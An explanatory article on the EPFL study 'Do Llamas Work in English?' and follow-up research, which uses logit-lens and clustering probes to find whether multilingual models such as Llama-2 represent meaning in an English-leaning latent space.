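# "Do Llamas Work in English?": the EPFL study of the language inside Llama-2

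## The question and the design of the experiment

Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and most of their training text is English. Yet they can also answer questions and write in many other languages, including some that make up a tiny part of their training data. One explanation is that they use English as a pivot language, an intermediate step between input and output. Given a question in Chinese, the model would translate it into English, work out the answer in English, and then translate the answer into Chinese.

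In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The four researchers worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and published the study in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2024 meeting in Bangkok. Some people already believed the explanation. The paper quotes a 2023 news report from Estonia, according to which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian", but the researchers knew of no experiment that had tested this.

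If the claim were true, English habits could carry over into the vocabulary, grammar and metaphors a model uses in other languages, and possibly into the way it describes emotions or time. Otherwise, researchers would still have to explain how a model trained on so little Estonian text can handle the language at all.

### Pivoting outside the model and inside it

People can deliberately make a model pivot through English by translating the prompt first. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, measured how much this helps. They had professional translators put 250 English school maths problems into ten languages, then gave the problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step in the language of the problem, it solved 26.4% on average, including the English originals. It solved 31.6% when it reasoned in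 English about the untranslated problems, and 45.6% when the researchers first translated the problems into English with Google Translate. PaLM gained less, going from 48.1% to 51.3% and then 55.0%.

Robert West, who heads the EPFL laboratory and co-wrote the study, saw a drawback in this detour. In *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, he told EPFL's news service (2024) that "what you cannot express in English will not be expressed".

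Explicit pivoting of this kind produces English text that anyone can read. In implicit pivoting, the model would receive French and produce Chinese, and any English would exist only in the numbers it computes along the way. It is unclear from the maths results whether this happens, because a model that translated internally as well as Google Translate should have little to gain from using it, but one that translated badly would have a lot to gain. To find out, the EPFL group had to examine the computation itself, which requires a model with public parameters.

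### Llama-2's training text and sizes

Llama-2 met that condition, and its training text was overwhelmingly English. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report training the models on two trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, and can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. A language-identification program labelled 89.70% of the corpus as English. It could not identify the language of another 8.38%, some of which is programming code. Twenty-six other languages share the remaining 1.9% (approximately), with German at 0.17%, French at 0.16%, and Chinese and Russian at 0.13% each. Touvron and colleagues warned that the model might not be suitable for use in other languages.

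German and Chinese make up only a small share of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, but Wendler and colleagues estimate that this is still 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese. They therefore treat Llama-2 as a multilingual model. These estimates are rough because the published percentages appear to count documents, not tokens.

The study covers all three sizes of Llama-2 that Meta released, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. All three use the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a model that has to write Chinese. When a character has no token of its own, Llama-2 writes it as a sequence of bytes, which matters for the scoring.

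### How a prediction forms, and how to read it early

Llama-2 begins by replacing each token of the prompt with a fixed vector from a learned table. From then on every position in the prompt has one vector, its latent (many papers call it a hidden state). The latent keeps the same length throughout: 4,096 numbers in the 7B model, 5,120 in the 13B and 8,192 in the 70B. Each layer computes an update from the latents at this position and all earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there:

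hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + fⱼ(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the latent at position i after layer j, and fⱼ is the computation of layer j. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately.

After the last layer the model turns the latent at the final position into a prediction. It rescales the latent to a standard length and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens. The product is a list of 32,000 scores, known as logits. A token scores high when the latent points in a similar direction to that token's row. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

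P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. If one token's score is one point higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as high.

Since the latent has the same length after every layer, a researcher can apply this last step early, for example after layer 20 of 80, and see which token ranks highest. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The model's real prediction depends on the current latent plus the updates from all later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero.

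A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same final answer, but the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer only adds to the latent, which tends to keep neighbouring layers in the same coordinates, and a training penalty on large weights encourages the network to spread its work over many small steps. In GPT-2 the earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave shallow guesses (a word of the right type, for instance), and the later ones moved towards the final prediction. nostalgebraist also warned that the latents probably hold information that can't be read as tokens. Rimsky (2023), in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, had already applied a similar technique to the smallest Llama-2, and the EPFL team thanks her for sharing her code.

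There was a newer instrument, and the EPFL group turned it down. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, had found the logit lens unreliable on several models. On two of them its top guess was often just the input token, in more than half the layers. On another, GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

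TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The matrix A and the vector b differ from layer to layer, and training adjusts them until the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is an improvement for most purposes, but it would hide the evidence the EPFL study was looking for. Suppose a model is translating French into Chinese, and a middle latent lines up with the English word. Because the final prediction is Chinese, training would push A and b to turn that latent into the Chinese word, and the English word would disappear from the output.

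That reasoning seems right to the extent that the correction can learn the mapping, but it leaves the study with the cruder of the two methods. A lens that favours certain tokens whatever the prompt could well favour English ones. The design offers some protection against this, because "Do Llamas Work in English?" scores only the English word that means the same as the correct answer, rather than English in general.

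### Three tasks with one right answer

The logit lens returns tokens without labelling their language, and a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts whose next word clearly belonged to one language. The next word also had to be obvious, so that they could recognise a correct prediction in any layer. They wrote three kinds of prompt, described here with Chinese as the output language.

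The translation task gives the model four solved examples and a fifth to complete. Each line gives a French word in quotation marks after the label "Français", then its Chinese equivalent after the label "中文" ("Chinese"). In the paper's example, the solved pairs are "vertu" (virtue) and 德, "siège" (seat) and 座, "neige" (snow) and 雪, and "montagne" (mountain) and 山. The last line gives "fleur" (flower) and stops right after the opening quotation mark of the Chinese word, so the next token should be 花. The prompt contains no English, so any English in the middle layers comes from the model.

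The repetition task has the same layout, with Chinese on both sides. The model is given 花 and has to write 花 again. In principle this is copying and doesn't require understanding the word. If the model still passes through English, that can't be a by-product of being asked to translate.

The cloze task, a fill-in-the-blank exercise, is somewhat harder because the prompt does not contain the answer in any language. The model reads a description of something with its name left blank and has to supply the name. Two solved examples come first. In the English version of the paper's example, these describe a ball as something used to play sports and a rock as a solid mineral. The sentence left for the model to complete describes something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. The researchers had GPT-4 write the sentences in English, then blanked out the target word and translated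 the result.

### Choosing the words

Chinese is the cleanest case because many Chinese words are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and the script puts no spaces between words. The EPFL team searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translation is also a single token. For each pair, the probability of the whole word in either language can be read from one entry in the model's list of 32,000 token probabilities.

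They then used the translation service DeepL to put the words into German, French and Russian, and gave it the cloze sentence along with each word so that it would pick the right sense of an ambiguous one. Two filters followed. The first removed any word that starts with the same token as its English counterpart: French "photographier" and English "photograph" both start with "photo", and a model that predicts "photo" has not yet committed itself to either language. The second removed items where DeepL had used one word in the sentence and another in isolation. What remained was this:

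| Language | Words | Of these, single tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |

French kept the fewest words, as expected given how much vocabulary and spelling it shares with English. The last column matters more for interpreting the results, because the model can always write a Chinese answer in one step but usually has to start a Russian answer with a fragment, which is weaker evidence of the word it is about to write.

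These counts apply to the repetition and cloze tasks. For translation, the authors pooled several input languages, so the Chinese results rest on 353 prompts: 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian. The French-to-Chinese prompts outnumber the French words in the table, apparently because words used only as input do not have to pass the filter against English look-alikes. Later studies extended these short lists of simple words and found ways to score words of several tokens.

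### Scoring a language

For each prompt the authors applied the logit lens to the latent of the last input token, the opening quotation mark, after every layer. The 70B model thus gives 80 probability distributions per prompt. From each one they calculated a score for the output language and a score for English. If w is the correct word in language ℓ, and Start(w) is the set of all tokens in the vocabulary that could begin w, then

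P(lang = ℓ) = Σ P(next token = t), summed over every t in Start(w)

Start(w) includes the beginnings of the word with and without a space in front. For Chinese and Russian, it also includes the word's first byte, which Llama-2 uses when it spells the word out in bytes.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" gives the example of "flower" and 花. The English score is the total probability of eight tokens: "f", "fl" and "flow" without a leading space, and "f", "fl", "flo", "flow" and "flower" with one. The Chinese score is the total probability of two tokens, the character 花 and the byte E8, the first of the three bytes that encode it. To use invented numbers, if the lens gives "flower" with a space a probability of 0.50, "fl" 0.10, 花 0.15, and tokens outside both sets the remaining 0.25, the English score is 0.60 and the Chinese score is 0.15.

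The two scores add up to 0.75. Their definition doesn't require them to add up to one, and both can be close to zero in the same layer when the lens puts its probability on unrelated tokens.

The scoring also gives both languages credit for ambiguous tokens. The token "f" counts toward English although it could also begin "fish", "fire" or the French "fleur", which the prompt asks the model to translate. The byte E8 counts toward Chinese although 4,096 different characters begin with it. A high English score is therefore strong evidence of the word "flower" only when the probability is on the longer tokens, and the summed score does not show which tokens have it. Confusion with French is less of a concern, because "Do Llamas Work in English?" reports that the input language received no probability in any layer of the translation task. Using the same prompts at every layer helps with the other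 ambiguities. The researchers average the scores over all the prompts of a task to get one curve for English and one for the output language. They then compare how the two curves rise and fall from the first layer to the last, and in most cases English rises first.

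## What Llama-2's layers showed and how the authors explained it

### English first, then Chinese

When Llama-2 translates a word into Chinese, the English word for it appears in the middle layers and fades before the end. Wendler and colleagues found this pattern in all three model sizes, on both the translation task and the cloze task. In the first half of the layers, the logit lens gives almost no probability to either the Chinese or the English word. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises steeply and then declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly at first, overtakes the English word's, and rises sharply over the last five layers. With "fleur" as the input, the middle layers of the 7B model give "flower", and 花 ranks first only at the end.

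The order is the same when the output language is German, French or Russian. In *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, West stressed that Chinese is more likely than English only in "the last four to five layers".

These curves cover just two words, so the researchers also drew a map of many words. They took the 70B model translating from German to Chinese and treated a token as close to a latent if the lens gave it a high probability there (the distance is −log P). They then used multidimensional scaling to place all the latents and tokens in two dimensions while preserving these distances as closely as possible. The English words formed one cluster and the Chinese words another. The latents' path from layer to layer passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

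The clusters suggest that a latent from the middle layers favours English words in general, as well as the English word with the right meaning. This is a slight problem for the study, because a lens biased towards English tokens could produce the same clusters.

### Where the pattern weakens

The pattern is less clear in the repetition task. In German, French and Russian, the probability of the English word still rises first, but that of the word in the output language follows sooner than in the other tasks. In Chinese, the output word's probability rises with the English word's or before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that English appears even in this task because the model may need some understanding of meaning to recognise that it only has to copy a word.

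"Do Llamas Work in English?" points to the vocabulary to explain the Chinese exception. All the Chinese words in the study are single tokens, whereas many of the words in the other languages are not. According to the paper, the detour through English seems weaker in languages that have their own whole-word tokens. If so, a vocabulary built around English disadvantages other languages by strengthening this detour, as well as by splitting their words into more pieces.

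Estonian fits this explanation badly. The researchers tested it on the 7B model, whose vocabulary has a single token for only one of the 99 Estonian words. On translation, the model succeeded less often than in the other languages, but its middle layers again gave the English word first. On the cloze task, the probability of the correct Estonian answer was slightly above zero in the middle layers, while the lens was giving English, but 0% after the last layer. Wendler and colleagues attribute this to the tiny amount of Estonian in the training data, and think that accepting synonyms or having people write the sentences might help.

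But on the repetition task, Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese does. A language with almost no single-token words behaved like the one in which every word is a single token. Perhaps the 7B model learned these Estonian words so poorly that it copies the fragments without representing their meaning, but the study doesn't test this. A lack of single-token words may well increase the model's use of English in these layers, but something else must also affect it.

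### Entropy and token energy

Two further measurements led the EPFL group away from the simple translation story. The first is entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 1 if two tokens are equally likely, and about 15 if 32,000 are. In the first half of Llama-2's layers it is around 14 bits, so the lens's predictions are close to random guesses. Entropy falls sharply in the same layers where the probability of English rises, then stays low except for a small rebound as probability moves from English to Chinese. The rebound is expected, since an even split between two words already gives 1 bit.

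The second measurement, token energy, doesn't depend on probabilities. It compares the direction of a latent with the rows of the unembedding matrix U. The cosine of the angle between a latent and a row is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Writing uₜ for the row of token t and v for the size of the vocabulary, the squared token energy of a latent h is

E(h)² = [ (1/v) Σₜ cos²(h, uₜ) ] / [ (1/v²) Σₛ Σₜ cos²(uₛ, uₜ) ]

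The numerator is the average squared cosine between the latent and all the tokens, and the denominator is the same average between the tokens themselves. An energy of 1, or 100%, means that the latent is as well aligned with the tokens as a typical token is.

For example, a model might have three dimensions and only two tokens, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The latent (0.2, 0, 0.98) has a cosine of 0.2 with the first token and 0 with the second, so the numerator is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. Each token has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so the denominator is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The squared energy is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the energy is 0.2. Most of this latent lies along the third axis, which affects neither token's score, though later layers can still use what is stored there.

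A latent with so little energy can still produce a confident prediction, because a small part of it can determine the prediction while the rest carries something else. Wendler and colleagues do not work this out, but it can be roughly calculated from their figures. A token's score is the length of the latent, times the length of the token's row in U, times the cosine between them. In the 70B model, the normalised latent has a length of √8192, or about 90.5, and the rows of U have an average length of 1.52, so the product of the two lengths is about 138. If one token's cosine is 0.05 higher than another's, its score is about 6.9 points higher, which makes it nearly 1,000 times as likely. A token whose cosine is 0.1 higher than every other token's would get about 97% of the probability.

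### Three phases, and a space of concepts

For the 70B model translating into Chinese, the measurements divide the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading word | Name in the authors' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither | Input space |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | Still near 20% | English | Concept space |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese | Output space |

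The boundaries are approximate, and the values are averages over many prompts. Layers 41 to 70 need explaining because the lens already gives the right meaning, in English, yet the latent is no better aligned with the output tokens than in earlier layers.

According to Wendler and colleagues, in input space the model is still processing the text it was given, joining the pieces of split words and combining words into larger units of meaning. These steps don't directly concern the next token, so the latents stay nearly perpendicular to the token directions and the lens shows no definite token.

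In concept space, the latent represents an idea, such as a flower, and lies near the tokens that can express it, including synonyms and words in several languages. English words lie nearest because the training data contained so much English. The latent also carries the context and the language the answer must be in, which keeps the energy low. In output space, the model turns the idea into a word in the requested language and discards whatever is no longer needed for the next token, so the energy rises.

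The paper illustrates this with a sphere. All the tokens sit on the equator, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-to-back direction stands for meaning, here how sweet something is, and the vertical direction holds context and other information. A latent starts at the north pole, where it is perpendicular to every token. It turns towards the meaning "sweet", then moves along the equator to the Chinese word 甜.

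With invented numbers, the sketch also shows how the logit lens can return an English word when the latent doesn't lean towards English. The first coordinate is language (negative for English), the second is meaning and the third is everything else. "Sweet" is at (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and 甜 is at (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the English word has the larger meaning coordinate. A latent at (0, 0.5, 0.87) leans towards neither language, but its cosine is about 0.4 with "sweet" and 0.3 with 甜, so the lens would return "sweet". It would also return "sweet" for a latent at (−0.3, 0.4, 0.87), which does lean towards English.

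### From nearest word to internal language

The measurements therefore show that, of all the output tokens, English ones lie nearest to the middle-layer latents. They do not show that the model translates by first arriving at the English word and then continuing as if that word had been in the prompt. Wendler and colleagues reject this explanation, mainly because the token energy is low, which means that much of the latent points in directions that have little to do with any output word, English or Chinese.

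The low energy gives only limited support to the idea that the middle layers represent concepts rather than English words. Even in the last layers, just before the model outputs the Chinese word, the energy is only about 30%. Since most of a latent can be unrelated to the word about to be produced, 20% in the middle layers doesn't rule out that an English word has already been selected there. Low energy also doesn't show what the rest of the latent contains. "Concept" is a reasonable guess, because the lens recovers the right meaning, but the rest could also be information about the prompt's layout or intermediate results for later layers.

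The lens also cannot detect a component that is perpendicular to all the token directions. No direction in Llama-2 is perpendicular to all of them, because the 32,000 rows of U together span every dimension, but the rows vary much more along some axes than others. A quarter of the principal components (the perpendicular axes along which the rows vary most) accounts for half of the variance, and 54% of them account for four-fifths. Whatever the model stores along the remaining axes has little influence on the lens.

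The softmax also turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability. If a cosine lead of 0.05 makes a token 1,000 times as likely, the English word can get nearly all the probability even when the latent is only slightly closer to it than to the Chinese word. This might also be why the input language never gets noticeable probability in the translation task, even though a shared concept should lie fairly near the French word too. English does dominate the probabilities, but one can't infer from this that the latents are overwhelmingly English.

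Finally, the language scores come only from the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its answer. If Llama-2 translated its input into English, traces of this would probably appear earlier, at the position of the French word, which the scores do not cover.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" argues that the model's internal common language consists of concepts, and that these are "biased toward English". It still calls English a pivot, in the sense that meanings lie close to it, but not that the model passes through English words. West told EPFL's news service that the model represents concepts "similarly to English words". The article's summary more loosely describes models that "seem to use English internally", although the body explains the theory of concepts.

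Popular accounts left out much of this. TechGriffin's *AI chatbots ‘think’ in English, research finds* (2024) applied the result to the models behind AI chatbots generally and kept little of the difference beyond the quotation marks around "think". The difference matters in practice because a model that really translated everything into English words would lose any distinction those words can't express. A latent that merely lies near an English word can keep such a distinction in its other directions, and later layers could use it in writing the answer.

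### The study's limits and the question of bias

Wendler and colleagues describe their tasks as "toy-like". Each task has a single obvious next word, which makes the answer easy to score but is much simpler than writing a paragraph or answering a question about local customs. They call for work that goes beyond single tokens. They also acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space in its original 8,192 dimensions. The three-dimensional sphere is consistent with the measurements but doesn't show that space's actual structure. Apart from a brief check on Mistral-7B, the results concern only Llama-2, and the method doesn't work on the closed models that most people use.

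The authors' larger concern is that concepts close to English could bring the attitudes of English speakers with them. The study did not measure this. None of its three tasks has an answer that depends on culture; the word for "flower", for example, refers to the same thing in all the languages tested. The authors propose borrowing experiments from psycholinguistics, where researchers have found that the same concept can carry different emotional values in different languages. They also want the measurements repeated on versions of Llama-2 with a different mix of languages. West suggested testing language models for biases as if they were human subjects, using behavioural tests in several languages, and spoke of people's worry about a "potential monoculture".

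Three of the four authors later worked on *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), a study of cultural defaults in seven newer models. Each question had two possible answers, one American and one from a country where the test language is spoken. A question might ask, for example, which of two names is more common locally. The models chose the local answer more often when the question was in English and began with, say, "I live in Turkey" than when it was in Turkish and named no country. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. The models evidently had the local knowledge, but often didn't use it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

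This differs somewhat from the English bias that the 2024 paper described. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time when no country was stated and 91% when one was. For American answers to questions in English, the figures were 60% and 90%. Guessing would give 50%, so without a stated country the model seems mostly undecided, and it did only slightly better on American answers than on Turkish ones. Veselovsky and colleagues did not compare these answers with logit-lens readings, so it remains unclear whether a concept space close to English has anything to do with them.

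*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that a model answers better when the lens finds the same latent language from layer to layer. It gave three models translation tasks and questions about particular countries, after filling part of the prompt with a text in English, Japanese or Chinese. The text described the culture and history of a region where people speak one of these languages and ended with an instruction to act as if in that setting, so it could have influenced the answers about countries directly, regardless of its effect on the latent language. On the country questions, the correlation between inconsistency in the latent language and accuracy ranged from −0.97, which fits the hypothesis, to +0.98, which contradicts it. Each correlation rests on only five data points, so these extremes mean little, but the study found no general rule that a consistent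 latent language produces better answers.

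## Reading the hidden states of other models, and with other probes

### Models trained on other languages

Wendler and colleagues also tested one model outside the Llama family, Mistral-7B. Under the logit lens, English appeared before the requested language, as it had in Llama-2. In an appendix, they take this as a sign of "the universality of our findings", but in the limitations section they more cautiously call it "initial evidence". Because Mistral-7B is also English-dominated, the result can't show whether the pattern comes from the training text.

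If it does, a model trained on a lot of Japanese should have Japanese words in its middle layers. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on eight models, two for each of four languages. One model in each pair was English-centric before its developers trained it further on the pair's language. The other was trained on a mixture of languages from the start.

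| Specialised language | English-centric model trained further | Trained from scratch on a mixture (English / specialised language) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow 13B, from Llama-2 | LLM-jp-3 13B (45.8% / 48.6%) |
| Chinese | Chinese-LLaMA-2 13B, from Llama-2 | Baichuan2 13B (shares undisclosed) |
| French | Claire-Mistral 7B, from Mistral | Lucie 7B (33.3% / 32.1%) |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic 7B, from Llama-2 | Jais 6.7B (59.0% / 29.4%) |

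The test words came from 166 pairs of Chinese and Japanese words that have the same meaning but different characters, which GPT-4 translated into the other languages. To score a word of several tokens, the researchers fed the model the correct tokens one at a time and multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave at a particular layer:

P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of all of a word's tokens avoids giving credit for ambiguous beginnings such as "f", which the EPFL scoring did. However, it lowers the scores of languages whose words split into many tokens, since three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give only 0.51.

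On fill-in-the-blank sentences, Llama-2's middle layers again gave English words. In the further-trained models, words in the specialised language appeared in early layers, but English was still stronger in most of them, including Swallow, whose further training text was 90% Japanese. The models trained on a mixture of languages from the start mostly gave words in their specialised language and very little English. Zhong and colleagues name only Lucie as an exception, which they attribute to words that exist in both English and French. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, so a language can apparently be strongest in the middle layers without being the largest in the training data.

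In translation, the middle layers sometimes gave a language that was neither the source nor the target. When the French word "préparation" was being translated into Chinese (准备), Llama-2's middle layers gave the English fragment "prepar", LLM-jp-3's gave the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's gave both. Japanese was stronger in the earlier of these layers when the source language resembled Japanese, and in the later ones when the target did. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. In English-to-Chinese translation, several languages, including Japanese, were active in layers 20 to 27, but English still had the highest probability.

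A space of concepts could produce these results if the words nearest to it differ from model to model. But the models in the table may differ from Llama-2 in vocabulary as well as in training text. Trinley and colleagues note that Chinese-LLaMA-2 has about 20,000 extra tokens. The EPFL group had suggested that processing takes less of a detour through English when a language has its own whole-word tokens, and the comparison doesn't separate any effect of vocabulary from that of training text.

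### The highest mountain in "our country"

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the middle layers favour facts about the wrong country. They wrote 49 questions whose answers vary by country. For the Japanese part, they asked a specialised model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded both answers. They then replaced the country's name with "our country", asked again in Japanese, and tracked the probability of the two recorded answers across the layers.

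The paper illustrates this with the question of the highest mountain in "our country". Llama-2's middle layers give McKinley, the highest mountain in the United States, and those of the Japanese-specialised models give 富士山 (Mount Fuji). Averaged over the questions, Llama-2 favoured the American answers in most of its middle layers and switched to the Japanese ones only near the end. In at least one case it never switched, and named English as the official language of "our country" although the question was in Japanese. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered correctly, and the right answer appeared in much earlier layers. When the questions were in English, all three models favoured the American answers.

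These results link the middle layers to cultural defaults more directly than the later EPFL study does, since that study looked only at final answers. But the American reference answers are in English and the Japanese ones in Japanese, so the test mixes culture with language. If a latent represented Mount Fuji and lay close to its English name, it would raise neither score. Japanese answers may therefore have low probability in Llama-2's middle layers partly because Japanese words usually become probable only in later layers. McKinley is harder to explain this way, because it is a different mountain, not a translation of Mount Fuji. The test also has only forty-nine questions and one country for each language, which is little to generalise from.

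### Nouns, verbs and grammatical words

Each of these prompts has one expected answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studies freer writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B, Google's Gemma-2-27B, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B each generate 720 sentences. For every word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens that the logit lens decoded from the latents.

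In one example, Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English. This was typical. All four models often took nouns and verbs through English, while Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 seldom did so with prepositions, articles and conjunctions. Over all words, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* gives these shares:

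| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The gap between nouns and grammatical words is evidence against literal translation, because a model that drafted its sentence in English and then translated it would need the English grammatical words too. But part of the gap may come from how words were matched between languages, since a word like "du" ("of the") has no one-word equivalent in English.

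*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) instead measured the total logit-lens probability of words that serve a grammatical function only in English. When the source language was English and the target was Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, this total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to a peak of 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. English grammatical words can therefore be prominent in the middle layers, at least when the source language is English.

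Schut and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to training, because Aya-23 covers the most languages and Gemma-2 the fewest. Dutch doesn't fit this explanation. Only Aya-23 had a large amount of Dutch in its training data, yet it used English for Dutch words more often than Llama-3.1 did. The researchers also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and used English less often on average. The percentages also aren't directly comparable with the EPFL curves. They measure how often the English word appeared, whether or not it was more probable than the word in the output language, and they include words such as "water" that are the same in Dutch and English.

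They also observed that "growing" appeared in Llama-3.1's latents several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken" ("grow"), which they take as a hint that the model plans words ahead in English. But the prompt, "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), already contains a verb with that meaning, so the English word may just reflect the input.

Schut and colleagues conclude from the logit lens and a steering experiment that models make decisions about meaning in a space close to English. They present this as a challenge to the idea of a universal concept space. But Wendler and colleagues, the EPFL group, also placed their concept space closer to English than to other languages, so the two groups disagree less than it seems.

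### A matrix trained for the last layer

Each of these results relies on the logit lens, which assumes that the unembedding matrix can decode latents from the middle of a network. Training fits this matrix only to the last layer. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, object that earlier latents may not suit the matrix, in which case the decoded tokens could be misleading.

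Shani and Basirat instead compared latents with other latents. They took 100 sentences in each of nine languages, with the same content in every language, and ran them through two multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. At each layer, they reduced the number of dimensions and fitted one Gaussian cluster (a bell-shaped cloud of points) to the latents of each language. For any latent h, they could then calculate the probability that it belonged to the cluster of language T:

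P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / Σ_L N(h; μ_L, Σ_L)

N is the density of a cluster at the point h, μ is the cluster's centre and Σ_T is its spread. The denominator sums over all nine languages. A language's dominance score is the average of P(T | h) over latents from texts in the other eight languages. If these models translated everything into English internally, latents from French or Arabic text should fall into the English cluster and give English a high score.

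In the middle layers, most languages, including English, scored around 0.1, and in the first and last layers the scores were close to zero. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models build shared representations in the middle layers and do not rely on a single dominant language. The middle-layer scores fit this well, because if the clusters overlapped almost completely, the nine languages would be about equally likely and each would score around 1/9, or 0.11.

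Hindi had the highest score, 0.20 in mGPT. Nobody had proposed Hindi as a pivot language, and Shani and Basirat have no firm explanation, though they mention its script, its punctuation and the number of tokens per word. Clusters of latents can evidently reflect properties of a text that have little to do with the language a model works in, so this method isn't neutral either.

The study also doesn't test the original claim directly. Its versions of mGPT and BLOOM have 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than even the smallest Llama-2. English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, far less than in Llama-2's. mGPT was trained on 61 languages, with English and Russian the most prominent. If English leads in Llama-2 because of its share of the training data, one would expect it to lead least in these two models. But the logit lens couldn't have reliably tested this in BLOOM, one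 of the models on which Belrose and colleagues had found it unreliable.

### Three probes on the same latents

The most informative comparison applies several probes to the same latents in models including Llama-2. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) did this with up to 12 models and 27 languages in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* They also work at EPFL, but none of them co-wrote the 2024 study. They use "latent language" to mean the language that a probe attributes to a latent, whether or not the model uses that language in any deeper sense.

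They first repeated the EPFL scoring on prompts with known answers, using the 7B version of Llama-2, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, an openly documented Swiss model. In Llama-2, English words often kept a fairly high probability across the layers, even when English was neither the source nor the target language. The English signal was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, where the probability of the target language rose earlier. The models with weaker English signals also had better multilingual ability. On INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional knowledge in many languages, Llama-2 got 27.7% right, Aya-23 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%. These results support the original finding for Llama-2 and suggest that it depends on how a model was trained.

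The next test used INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English. The researchers took latents from the middle of each prompt and read them with the raw logit lens, the tuned lens, and Gaussian clusters, which Shani and Basirat had also used. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and ran a language-identification program on them.

The methods gave systematically different results. The raw logit lens detected the most English, more than the scoring with known answers had. The tuned lens mostly detected the language of the prompt, as the EPFL group had expected when it decided against using that lens. The Gaussian clusters also tended to indicate the prompt's language, most noticeably in models of intermediate multilingual ability. In the third quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, for instance, the logit lens still detected a lot of English,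 while the clusters already indicated the prompt's language. In Apertus, both methods detected little English.

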